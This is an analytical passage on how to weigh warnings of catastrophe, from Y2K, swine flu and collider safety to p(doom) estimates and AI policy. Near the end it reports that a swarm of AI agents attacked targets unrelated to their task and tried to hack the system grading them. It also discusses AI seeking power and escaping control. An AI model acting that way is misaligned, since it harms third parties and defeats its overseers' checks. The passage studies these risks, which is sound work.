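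Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion on Y2K repairs. American and Russian officers sat together in Colorado on New Year's Eve to watch for false missile warnings. The failures that followed were mostly small. A US spy satellite system stopped processing data for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

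The swine flu warning began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new virus and one died. Hansen and Tickner explain that the virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed at least 40 million people. Experts also believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, and two popular theories of flu cycles implied that one was due. The Center for Disease Control recommended vaccinating the whole population, and the experts President Ford consulted all agreed.

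One member of the centre's advisory committee suggested instead storing the vaccine until the virus spread, but the committee never properly discussed this option. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. The pandemic never came, but about 40 million Americans had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths.

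That outcome doesn't show that Ford decided badly. The programme and the lawsuits it provoked cost roughly $225 million. The relatively mild pandemic of 1968 had caused $3.9 billion in losses and 33,000 American deaths. If vaccination could have prevented half of the financial losses from a similar pandemic, the programme was worth its cost as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above about 12%, even without counting lives saved. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the decision was an overreaction, given what scientists knew at the time.

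### Warnings that prevent what they predict

When people act on a warning and remove the danger, the warning can look false afterwards. Italy and Russia did far less than the United States to prepare their computers for the year 2000 and had few serious problems, which suggests that some of the $300 billion spent on preparations was wasted. But they relied less on computers and could use software that suppliers had already repaired for other customers, so their experience can't show what would have happened if nobody had fixed anything.

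The ozone warning is easier to judge because scientists can calculate what continued CFC production would have done. Molina and Rowland predicted what would happen if the world kept releasing the gases, so their prediction can be true even though the world stopped. Ehrlich's forecast cannot be defended this way because he wrote that no crash programme could prevent the famines.

People remember some warnings much better than others. Suppose 20 of 100 warnings are true, and a historian later hears of 90% of the true ones, because disasters followed, but only 10% of the false ones. She will know of 18 true warnings and 8 false ones, and may conclude that most warnings are true. A critic who collects embarrassing predictions will have too many false warnings in his sample. Neither can correct the count without knowing how many warnings of each kind are missing.

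### The anthropic shadow

Extinction could also distort the record, because it leaves nobody to write history. Everyone who studies the past finds that humanity survived, however dangerous the past was. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this leads people to underestimate the risk of catastrophes such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković 2007) gives a simple model of how survivors' records can understate the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 200 planets like ours, 100 have an eruption, and people survive on ten of those. That leaves 110 planets with historians, and only ten of them, or 9%, have an eruption in their records, while the true chance is 5.5 times as high.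 In general, if P is the chance of an eruption and Q is the chance of surviving it, the share of historians who find one is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If nobody could survive an eruption, no historian would find one in the records.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, apply the same reasoning to events that would destroy the whole planet, and look for evidence that isn't biased by the fact that we survived. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe. The Earth formed fairly late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, so they infer that these events strike a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. This limit doesn't apply to dangers created by technology, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes.

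Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is evidence of safety. A researcher who recruits ten centenarians learns nothing about whether their diet is safe from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. If he had picked the ten at random when they were young and all had reached 100, he would have learned a great deal. Thomas argues that it is a mistake to assume humanity is like the recruited centenarians.

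Ćirković's figures can illustrate the reply. Suppose people have survived 11 periods, have one eruption in their records, and want to know whether the chance of an eruption in any given period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if it is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| The record shows one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% |
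| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

Among survivors, a record with one eruption is about four times as likely if eruptions are common as if they are rare, which is the effect behind the anthropic shadow. But surviving at all is 280 times as likely if eruptions are rare. Together, these facts favour rare eruptions by about 72 to 1, the same as for one head in 11 tosses of a coin, where nobody's survival depends on the result.

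Thomas also imagines a Martian who has studied the Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened here. She can treat our survival as ordinary evidence, and a human who knows the same facts has no good reason to disagree with her. Philosophers still dispute what people can infer from their own existence, and Thomas's argument relies on one view. But the forum post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* reaches the same conclusion by assuming instead that people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers who exist.

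Even if Thomas is right, a short record of survival is weak evidence that a risk is low. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. If the chance of a nuclear war that killed everyone had been 1% a year, we would still have had a 44% chance of surviving this long. Highly capable AI has an even shorter record, and its risk may rise as it improves, so past survival is a poor guide to that risk.

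### Have people always predicted the end?

If survival counts as evidence, past failed predictions of catastrophe are evidence only against new predictions made on similar grounds. Sceptics often apply them more broadly, dismissing warnings about AI because people have always predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. A preacher who found the date of Judgement Day in scripture and a chemist who measured how chlorine destroys ozone both predicted disasters on a large scale, but their predictions had little else in common.

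The choice of which predictions to count can reverse a decision. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success on the next trial by adding one to the number of past successes and dividing by the number of trials plus two. For Rode and Fischbeck's 48 expired climate forecasts, none of which came true, it gives 1/50, or 2%. Adding 1,000 failed religious prophecies lowers the estimate to about 0.1%. With the earlier break-even probability of 0.4%, the climate forecasts alone would support restraining a technology, but the larger list wouldn't.

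Long-range predictions about technology are a closer comparison, and they have been both too high and too low. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and expected technological progress to become almost infinitely fast by 2025. Coal output had been doubling about every ten years. At that rate it would have grown roughly 4,000-fold by now, but it has grown only about tenfold. A century later, in 2005, the forecaster Theodore Modis assumed that growth always levels off and estimated that internet use would stabilise at around 72% of the population. In the United States it has reached about 92%.

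Some fields have been easier to predict than others. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations as very likely by 2000. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that reviewers had judged about 80% of the predictions about computing and communications correct, compared with fewer than half in other fields. A general distrust of long-range predictions is therefore a weak reason to expect slow progress in AI, which forecasters have recently underestimated. However, Fisher and Severini argue that predictions of how a technology will affect society depend as much on assumptions about history as on technical knowledge.

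### What set the sound warnings apart

Mazur found that warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were more than twice as likely to be true as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true if no other health scares were already in the news when they appeared. The amount of publicity a warning received made no difference to how likely it was to be true.

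Other people could test the causes identified in the ozone and computer warnings, and the tests confirmed them. Ehrlich was also right that the population would keep growing, but he was wrong about how farmers and governments would respond. The flu experts were right that the virus was new but wrong about whether it would spread. Fischbeck sees a similar weakness in climate forecasts. Scientists may be right that the sea will rise, but the damage also depends on what people do to protect themselves.

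Unsound forecasts also tended to be too certain. About 43% of the climate forecasts that Rode and Fischbeck collected didn't mention uncertainty. Scientists acknowledged uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while other people did so in fewer than half of theirs. Forecasts that didn't mention uncertainty were easier to find online, so the failed forecasts people remember probably come disproportionately from the least careful forecasters.

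Warnings of extinction from AI share some features with both groups. Researchers can check the first steps of the argument on present systems, but the later steps depend partly on how people will respond, which Ehrlich misjudged. Jacob Coxon's warning came in a social media post after a summer of alarming news about AI. Mazur's findings suggest that both the medium and the timing make it less credible than a research paper published in a quiet year, although he studied hazards such as pesticides and drugs, which may be a poor guide to AI.

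### How large a discount

The record justifies heavily discounting any forecast that civilisation is nearly certain to collapse by a particular date. If each of the 48 expired climate forecasts had independently had a 10% chance of coming true, the chance of all of them failing would have been only 0.6%. At 1% each, it would have been 62%. The failures are strong evidence against forecasts of 10% or more but very little evidence against forecasts of 1%. Getting evidence against a rate of 0.4% at the usual 5% significance level would take about 750 independent failures, and forecasts that repeat one another aren't independent.

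Reassurances should also be treated with some skepticism. The European Environment Agency filled most of two volumes with cases in which authorities wrongly played down dangers, and NASA's managers made the same mistake with the Space Shuttle.

A forecaster who gives a disaster a 3% chance already expects it not to happen, so a list of disasters that didn't happen is a reason to lower her estimate only if the list is longer than she would expect. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' estimate was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. If these were rival estimates of how often forecasts of catastrophe come true, the 48 failed forecasts would be less than four times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one.

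## Whether doubt about the reasoning raises or lowers the estimate

The failure of earlier forecasts is weak evidence about whether a particular new argument is right. An estimate based on an argument must also allow for the chance that the argument is wrong. Sceptics usually treat this as a reason to lower a high p(doom). But the same doubt applies when physicists calculate that an experiment is almost perfectly safe, and in that case it raises the estimated risk.

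### When a calculation may be wrong

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of catastrophe only if the report's argument is sound. If A means that the argument is sound and X that the catastrophe happens, the total probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

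Here P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens, so the total probability of catastrophe is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

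A one in a thousand chance that the reasoning is flawed is an optimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill a patient.

Errors can enter through the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated the Earth's age as 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software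 used imperial units and another used metric.

This correction matters most when the original estimate is tiny. The same allowance that raises an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million would hardly change an estimate of 10%.

### Colliders and the atmosphere

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened near New York in 2000, physicists considered whether it might create strangelets, clumps of exotic matter that could convert the planet into the same material. A 1999 analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

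After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom argued that its safety case had overlooked the fact that people can only observe a planet that still exists. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The correction lowered the estimate, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean that the danger is greater. If Thomas is right that survival is ordinary evidence of safety, this part of the original argument may not have needed correcting.

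People worried mainly that CERN's Large Hadron Collider would create dangerous black holes. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that it was safe, each of which would still hold if the previous one failed. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made equally dangerous ones, which the Earth has survived. If they were stable and uncharged, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

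If each argument independently had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing together would be one in a million. The arguments share some physics, so the true figure is probably higher. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. With an estimate that low, almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the reasoning is wrong.

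Ord and colleagues calculated that if the collider's safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths below 1,000. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. A physicist could reply that experiments in new conditions have never destroyed a planet, and that a random mistake in a safety report is unlikely to hide a way to destroy one. If she put the chance of disaster given a flaw at one in a million, the expected deaths would be less than one, but the formula can't show whether the chance is that low.

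During the Second World War, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, starting a reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe never believed it and found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a fuller analysis in 1946, a year after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test. They found that even if nitrogen were far more reactive than they expected, hot air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. But the margin shrank as the temperature rose. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes their warning that it fell to a factor of about 1.6, and they called for further work.

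Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces the figure of a three in a million chance of destroying the world to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. In Buck's article, the figure was the highest risk at which Compton would have gone ahead, not the result of a calculation by the physicists, as people often say it was.

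The formula shows how hard it would have been to apply Compton's limit. Suppose the risk was zero if the physicists were right and one in a thousand if they had made a serious mistake. A 0.1% chance of such a mistake gives a total risk of one in a million, which is within the limit, but a 1% chance gives ten in a million, which is above it. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* quotes a later interview in which Bethe said he had been completely certain, and it also mentions Toby Ord's criticism that the calculations could have been wrong. Physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory confirmed in 1979 that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. Bethe was right about the physics, but the Castle Bravo designers, who worked at the same laboratory as the wartime physicists, showed that a skilled team can miss something important even when it knows the stakes.

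### The same formula for a high estimate

Suppose someone argues that AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone. A listener thinks the argument is 20% likely to be sound and would put the risk at 1% if it isn't. Her estimate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 1%, or about 19%, so in this case doubt about the argument lowers the estimate.

| Conclusion of the argument | Chance that it is sound | Risk if it isn't | Total risk |
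|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 90% | 20% | 1% | 19% |
| 90% | 20% | 30% | 42% |
| 0.01% | 80% | 5% | 1% |

The last row could describe an argument that AI is safe. A listener who finds it convincing, but would otherwise put the risk at 5%, ends up with an estimate 100 times higher than the argument's conclusion. In every row, doubt moves the total towards what the listener would believe without the argument. Sceptics and worried people start from different beliefs, so they can both call for humility and still disagree.

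The listener's estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed may also differ from her estimate before she heard it. If the strongest argument for catastrophe turned out, after twenty years of work, to contain a fatal error, that would be some evidence of safety, though hardly any if someone could easily repair the error.

When an argument concludes that the risk is as high as 90%, even a small chance that it is sound can justify action. In the earlier example, restraint became worthwhile at a risk of 0.4%. A listener who saw no risk apart from this argument would reach that threshold if she gave the argument about a 1 in 225 chance of being sound. Her decision therefore depends heavily on her estimate of that chance, which people often choose out of modesty.

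titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a man who knows little about volcanoes and gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years, because a lower number would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Someone who gives every unfamiliar argument a 5% chance of being right could make the same mistake.

How the question is asked also affects the answer. titotal cites a survey in which college graduates gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a median probability of 2%. When the researchers instead showed them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million. These figures are too far apart for both to be reasonable starting points.

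### Shrinking uncertain estimates

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people should lower rough estimates of how much good a donation does. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) illustrates this with a website that ranks beers. The site gives each beer ten imaginary reviews at the site-wide average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

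Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked out the mathematics for estimates that don't come from reviews. It combines the estimate with a prior, a distribution describing what someone expected beforehand, and weights each by the inverse of its variance:

adjusted value = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and someone estimates a charity's value at 10 with an error variance of 99. The estimate gets 1% of the weight, so the adjusted value is 0.1. With an error variance of 1, the adjusted value would be 5. If the typical error is as large as the claim, bigger claims get lower adjusted values. Karnofsky uses this result to resist Pascal's mugger.

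This calculation assumes that the prior and the errors both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that the estimate doesn't already include the prior. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* objects that many estimates do include it. If a forecaster first thought of 40% and cut it to 10% because catastrophes are rare, shrinking her figure again for the same reason counts their rarity twice.

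The same essay objects to using a bell curve as the prior, because a value ten standard deviations above the mean is then about 10²² times less likely than the mean. Such a prior all but rules out an exceptional charity before anyone has looked for one. Suppose instead that a project has a 50% chance of being worth 1 unit, a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth 100, and is otherwise worthless. An analyst reports that it is worth 100, a report four times as likely if she is right as if she is wrong. The chance of 100 units then adds only about 0.04 to the expected value, compared with about 0.5 from the chance of 1 unit. If the larger value were 10,000 units, it would add about 4 and account for most of the expected value.

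In a comment on Karnofsky's article, Ord wrote that people should adjust their estimates toward a prior, but that a bell curve isn't always the right one. Karnofsky thought people could rarely make this adjustment with an explicit formula, and preferred to state his intuition and let others criticise it. He later agreed that the adjustment doesn't rule out a charity with a strong case for its effectiveness.

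One could also apply the method to a p(doom) by measuring probabilities in powers of ten. Suppose a forecaster says 1 in 10, with a typical error of two powers of ten. A sceptic whose prior is centred on 1 in a million, with a spread of one power of ten, would lower the forecast to around 1 in 100,000. Someone whose prior has the same spread but is centred on 1 in 100 would get about 1.6%. The two agree about how unreliable the forecaster is, but their answers differ by a factor of about 1,600.

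### The optimiser's curse

Shrinkage is also the usual remedy for the optimiser's curse, which James Smith and Robert Winkler described in 2006. In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Luke Muehlhauser illustrates the curse with a choice between several options that are all worth zero. Even if the estimates are right on average, the option with the highest estimate will usually be an overestimated one. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten estimates will average about 1.5, and the highest of a hundred about 2.5.

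People who rank threats to humanity may overestimate the ones they rank highest. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) simulated an analyst who examines 100 threats and typically misjudges each one's probability by a factor of up to 100 in either direction. She usually estimated the probability of her top-ranked threat at around 1 in 100, when it was closer to 1 in a million. When she examined only ten threats, she typically overestimated the top one by a factor of about 1,000.

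One reader objected that these results follow from choosing numbers that make the errors vary much more than the true risks. titotal reran the model with smaller errors and more varied risks, and the typical overestimate was still more than a hundredfold. But the original model also assumes that a threat has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of a true probability above 1%. Anyone who accepts that assumption has nearly ruled out the AI experts' 3% before considering any evidence about AI. Other readers replied that many people became concerned about AI because of specific arguments, not because it topped a list.

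The curse could still distort comparisons between threats. In another version, half the threats had well-supported estimates and half had speculative ones. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-supported one, when in fact the well-supported threat was about four times as dangerous as the speculative one. This is a good reason to distrust a ranking that places AI far above nuclear war, for example, if the evidence about AI is much weaker.

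Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, accepts that the optimizer's curse is a problem but doubts that shrinking estimates toward a prior will solve it. Shrinkage works well for an organisation that has compared many past estimates with measured results. New causes lack those data, and an invented prior can make a guess look like a calculation. The author recommends looking for conclusions that hold up under several different models, as Giddings and Mangano did for black holes.

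### Arguments with many steps

A forecaster can also expose doubtful reasoning by estimating each step separately. In 2015 the election analyst Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance of surviving each, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was treating the stages as independent.

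Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate with a 90% chance of surviving each stage or a weak one with a 10% chance. His chance of surviving the first stage would be 50%, but his chance of surviving all six would be about 27%. A candidate who survived the first few stages was probably strong, so the probabilities for the later stages should have been much higher. A forecaster estimating an AI's chance of escaping human control needs to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, which may mean the AI is more capable or society less careful than she now expects.

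The best-known estimate of this kind for AI comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who in 2021 estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 40% | 21% |
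| Some systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity loses control | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his total to about 10%. Setting the first two steps to 100% would also give about 10%, and AI has advanced so much since 2021 that doing so no longer seems extreme. The total is very sensitive to changes in the individual probabilities. Assigning the six steps 80%, 90%, 60%, 80%, 60% and 95% would give about 20%, while 50%, 70%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 90% would give 0.6%.

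Multiplying the steps' probabilities helps correct the common mistake of finding a detailed story likely because each part seems likely. If five steps each have an 80% chance, the chance that all five happen is only 33%. But a disaster can also happen in ways the steps leave out. Carlsmith's steps don't cover a catastrophe after 2070, or an AI that does enormous damage without seeking power.

The method can also support the opposite conclusion. A pessimist might say that humanity survives only if researchers learn to control advanced AI, every company uses their methods, the methods keep working as AI improves, no government removes them and no criminal gets around them. If each step has an 80% chance, humanity has a 33% chance of surviving, so the risk is 67%. A reader should therefore ask whether every step is necessary, whichever side listed them.

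### The dispute over averages

In 2022 an entrant in an essay contest on AI risk claimed that most people had misread Carlsmith-style estimates. The entrant surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about each step, then ran 5,000 simulations, drawing one person's answer at random for every step. Ignoring the spread of answers gave a risk of 18.7%. The geometric mean of the simulated odds was 1.6%, and about half of the simulations gave less than 3%. Because the estimate multiplies the probabilities of the steps, one very low answer makes the result small, and high answers elsewhere can't make up for it because no probability exceeds 100%.

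The essay's method comes from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it in 2018 to "dissolve" the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens. If a coin toss decided whether the universe had ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but seeing none would be unsurprising because it had a 50% chance of happening.

The comparison doesn't hold for a forecast of AI catastrophe. The average number of civilisations is a poor guide to whether there are any. But a catastrophe that ends humanity can happen only once, so its overall probability is the average of its probabilities in the possible worlds. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, the overall risk is about 15%, whereas the geometric mean of the odds gives only 2%.

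The simulations also drew each answer separately and mixed answers from different people, which removes any link between one person's answers. For example, someone who thinks safe AI is hard to build may also think dangerous AI is hard to stop. The spread shows how much the respondents disagree, not how likely it is that the true risk is low.

The author was right that the average leaves out information a government needs. If the risk may be either 0.1% or 30%, finding out which is correct could be very valuable, whereas there is much less to discover if the risk is known to be 15%. In the running example, both averages, 1.6% and 18.7%, favour restraint. If restraint cost ten times as much, the break-even probability would be 4%, and the choice between them would determine the decision.

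### What would narrow the starting points

In those simulations, whether people could stop an AI that had begun to misbehave was one of the answers that best separated low-risk worlds from high-risk ones. Respondents who considered themselves experts put the chance of failure at about three in four, while the others put it at roughly one in two. Researchers can test part of this now by giving AI systems the chance to escape from isolated computers and seeing how quickly defenders notice. If defenders repeatedly failed against current systems, that would be a reason to raise the starting point. Success would be weaker evidence of safety, because future systems may be much more capable.

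Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a theory of disaster also correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. They also recommend that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another, acting as devil's advocates, tries to show a danger. The two teams would criticise each other's work over several rounds. For AI, teams could start from different assumptions and work without seeing each other's estimates. If they still reached similar figures, shared habits of thought would be less likely to explain the agreement.

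The chance that an argument is sound is harder to measure. Researchers could collect old arguments that a new technology would be disastrous or harmless, hide the outcomes, and ask people how likely each argument is to be sound. This would show how often arguments judged 20% likely to be sound actually are sound. To test for the optimiser's curse, titotal proposes asking research groups to rank risks whose true probabilities are known.

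Forecasters could help by stating separately the risk if the argument is sound, the chance that it is sound, and the risk if it isn't. Two people may both put the risk at 19%, one because she thinks an argument for a 90% risk has a 20% chance of being sound and the risk is otherwise about 1%, and the other because he thinks several unrelated dangers add up to 19%. If someone refuted the argument, her estimate would fall to about 1%, while his might hardly change.

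## Acting early or waiting for evidence

Testing whether people could contain a misbehaving AI takes months or years, and companies keep building more capable systems in the meantime. Without knowing how large the danger is, governments have to decide whether to act now or wait for better evidence. Much of the dispute over AI policy is about whether it would be worse to act too early or too late.

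### Keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered land that people could either develop or leave wild. Suppose a dam would supply electricity worth $10 million but destroy a valley. The valley is equally likely to be worth nothing or $18 million, so building the dam now has an expected gain of $1 million. Now suppose biologists could find out the valley's value within a year, and that the delay would cost $1 million in lost electricity. There is a 50% chance that they would find the valley worthless, and building the dam would then gain $9 million. Otherwise the dam would not be built, and the gain would be zero. Waiting therefore has an expected gain of $4.5 million, which is $3.5 million more than building at once.

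The extra $3.5 million is an option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more. It exists only if the biologists learn something; otherwise, the delay loses $1 million. Claude Henry, a French economist, showed in the same year that planners who treat the average outcome as certain will choose irreversible projects too often.

Extinction is permanent, so the value of keeping options open seems to favour restraint, but restrictions can also be hard to undo. Research teams break up, established firms come to depend on rules that keep out competitors, and patients die waiting for treatments that AI would have found sooner. A temporary limit on training leaves more choices open than either a permanent ban or the release of a model that anyone can download.

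### What a year's wait is worth

In the earlier example, restraint caused a loss of 2 units and halved the probability of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 1,000. Suppose the probability without restraint is 2% overall, including 0.1 percentage points in the coming year. Restraint now has an expected loss of 12 units, compared with 20 from proceeding. The government could also wait a year and then decide.

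Restraint would have halved the 0.1% risk, so waiting a year loses 0.05% of 1,000, or 0.5 units. In return, the government may learn that it doesn't need restraint. If the year's evidence settles the question, there is a 98% chance it will show that no catastrophe is coming, which would save 2 units, so waiting saves 1.96 units on average. If it doesn't, the government chooses restraint anyway and saves nothing. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of settling the question within the year is above about one in four.

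Evidence rarely settles a question completely, so a more realistic example is a test that detects most real dangers but gives a false alarm in 10% of cases where no catastrophe is coming.

| What the government does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Restrains the technology now | 12.0 |
| Waits, and learns nothing | 12.5 |
| Waits for a test that detects 80% of real dangers | 12.5 |
| Waits for a test that detects 90% of real dangers | 11.7 |
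| Waits, and the evidence settles the question | 10.5 |

A test that detects 80% of real dangers has no value here, because the government would choose restraint whatever the result. Even if the test gives no warning, the probability of catastrophe falls only to 0.43%, just above the break-even probability of 0.4%. If the test detects 90% of real dangers and gives no warning, the probability falls to about 0.21% and the government can proceed. A year without a warning is a good reason to proceed only if a real danger would very probably have produced one by then.

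Whether to wait depends on when the danger might come as well as how large it is. If 0.5 percentage points of the risk fell in the coming year, waiting would lose 2.5 units, more than even perfect evidence could save. Two people who both put the total risk at 2% can therefore disagree about waiting if one expects the danger within a few years and the other late in the century. The calculation assumes that restraint would be as easy next year as it is now.

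### Evidence that comes too late

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology early in its life but can't yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early days of motoring thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from unsurfaced roads. Collingridge recommended technologies and policies whose mistakes people could discover quickly and correct cheaply, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem.

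The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem in AI an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, but may face a serious danger unprepared if they wait. Veiga notes that the 2026 edition found early signs in current systems of some abilities relevant to a loss of control, though not at levels that could enable one, and called the likelihood, nature and timing of that risk "unusually ambiguous". That edition appeared in February, several months before AI models broke into other companies' systems.

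The losses from acting too early and too late are also hard to compare. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a failure to prepare would cause visible harm that people could blame on someone. The losses from premature rules are spread thinly, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. But they warn that anyone can defend almost any precautionary spending by pointing to a remote catastrophe. They don't advise waiting for experts to agree, because the disagreement may last until events settle it.

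Governments are also slow to act once they have evidence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts their pace with that of AI. He writes that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now do most of the coding at the leading AI companies. If a law takes two years to pass, a minister who waits for a warning needs it at least two years before the disaster.

### Slowing down now

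On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

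Outsiders can examine the break-in, but the 6–12 month figure is a forecast. The damage he describes would also fall far short of killing a tenth of humanity, although he expects the possible damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without better safeguards.

The strongest reason to slow down is that researchers could use the time to study AI models. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first proposed one, because models were too weak to show how a dangerous system might behave. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, slowing down has an option value like that of delaying the dam, but only if researchers do this work during the pause.

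Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in six million more deaths. A year's delay would save more people alive today than it lost only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. That is a small part of a 20% risk, but about a fifth of the 0.38% risk that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament.

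Restraint reduces the danger less if rivals don't stop. If it removed only a tenth of the danger instead of half, the break-even probability in the example would rise from 0.4% to 2%, and a government that put the risk at 2% would have no reason to prefer restraint. Amodei worries about China in particular. *P(doom)* (Ronacher, 2026) quotes his view that any agreement with China needs "ironclad verifiability" unless its limits are so modest that breaking them would bring no decisive military advantage. President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in September to share information on AI dangers, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that Trump then told journalists the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

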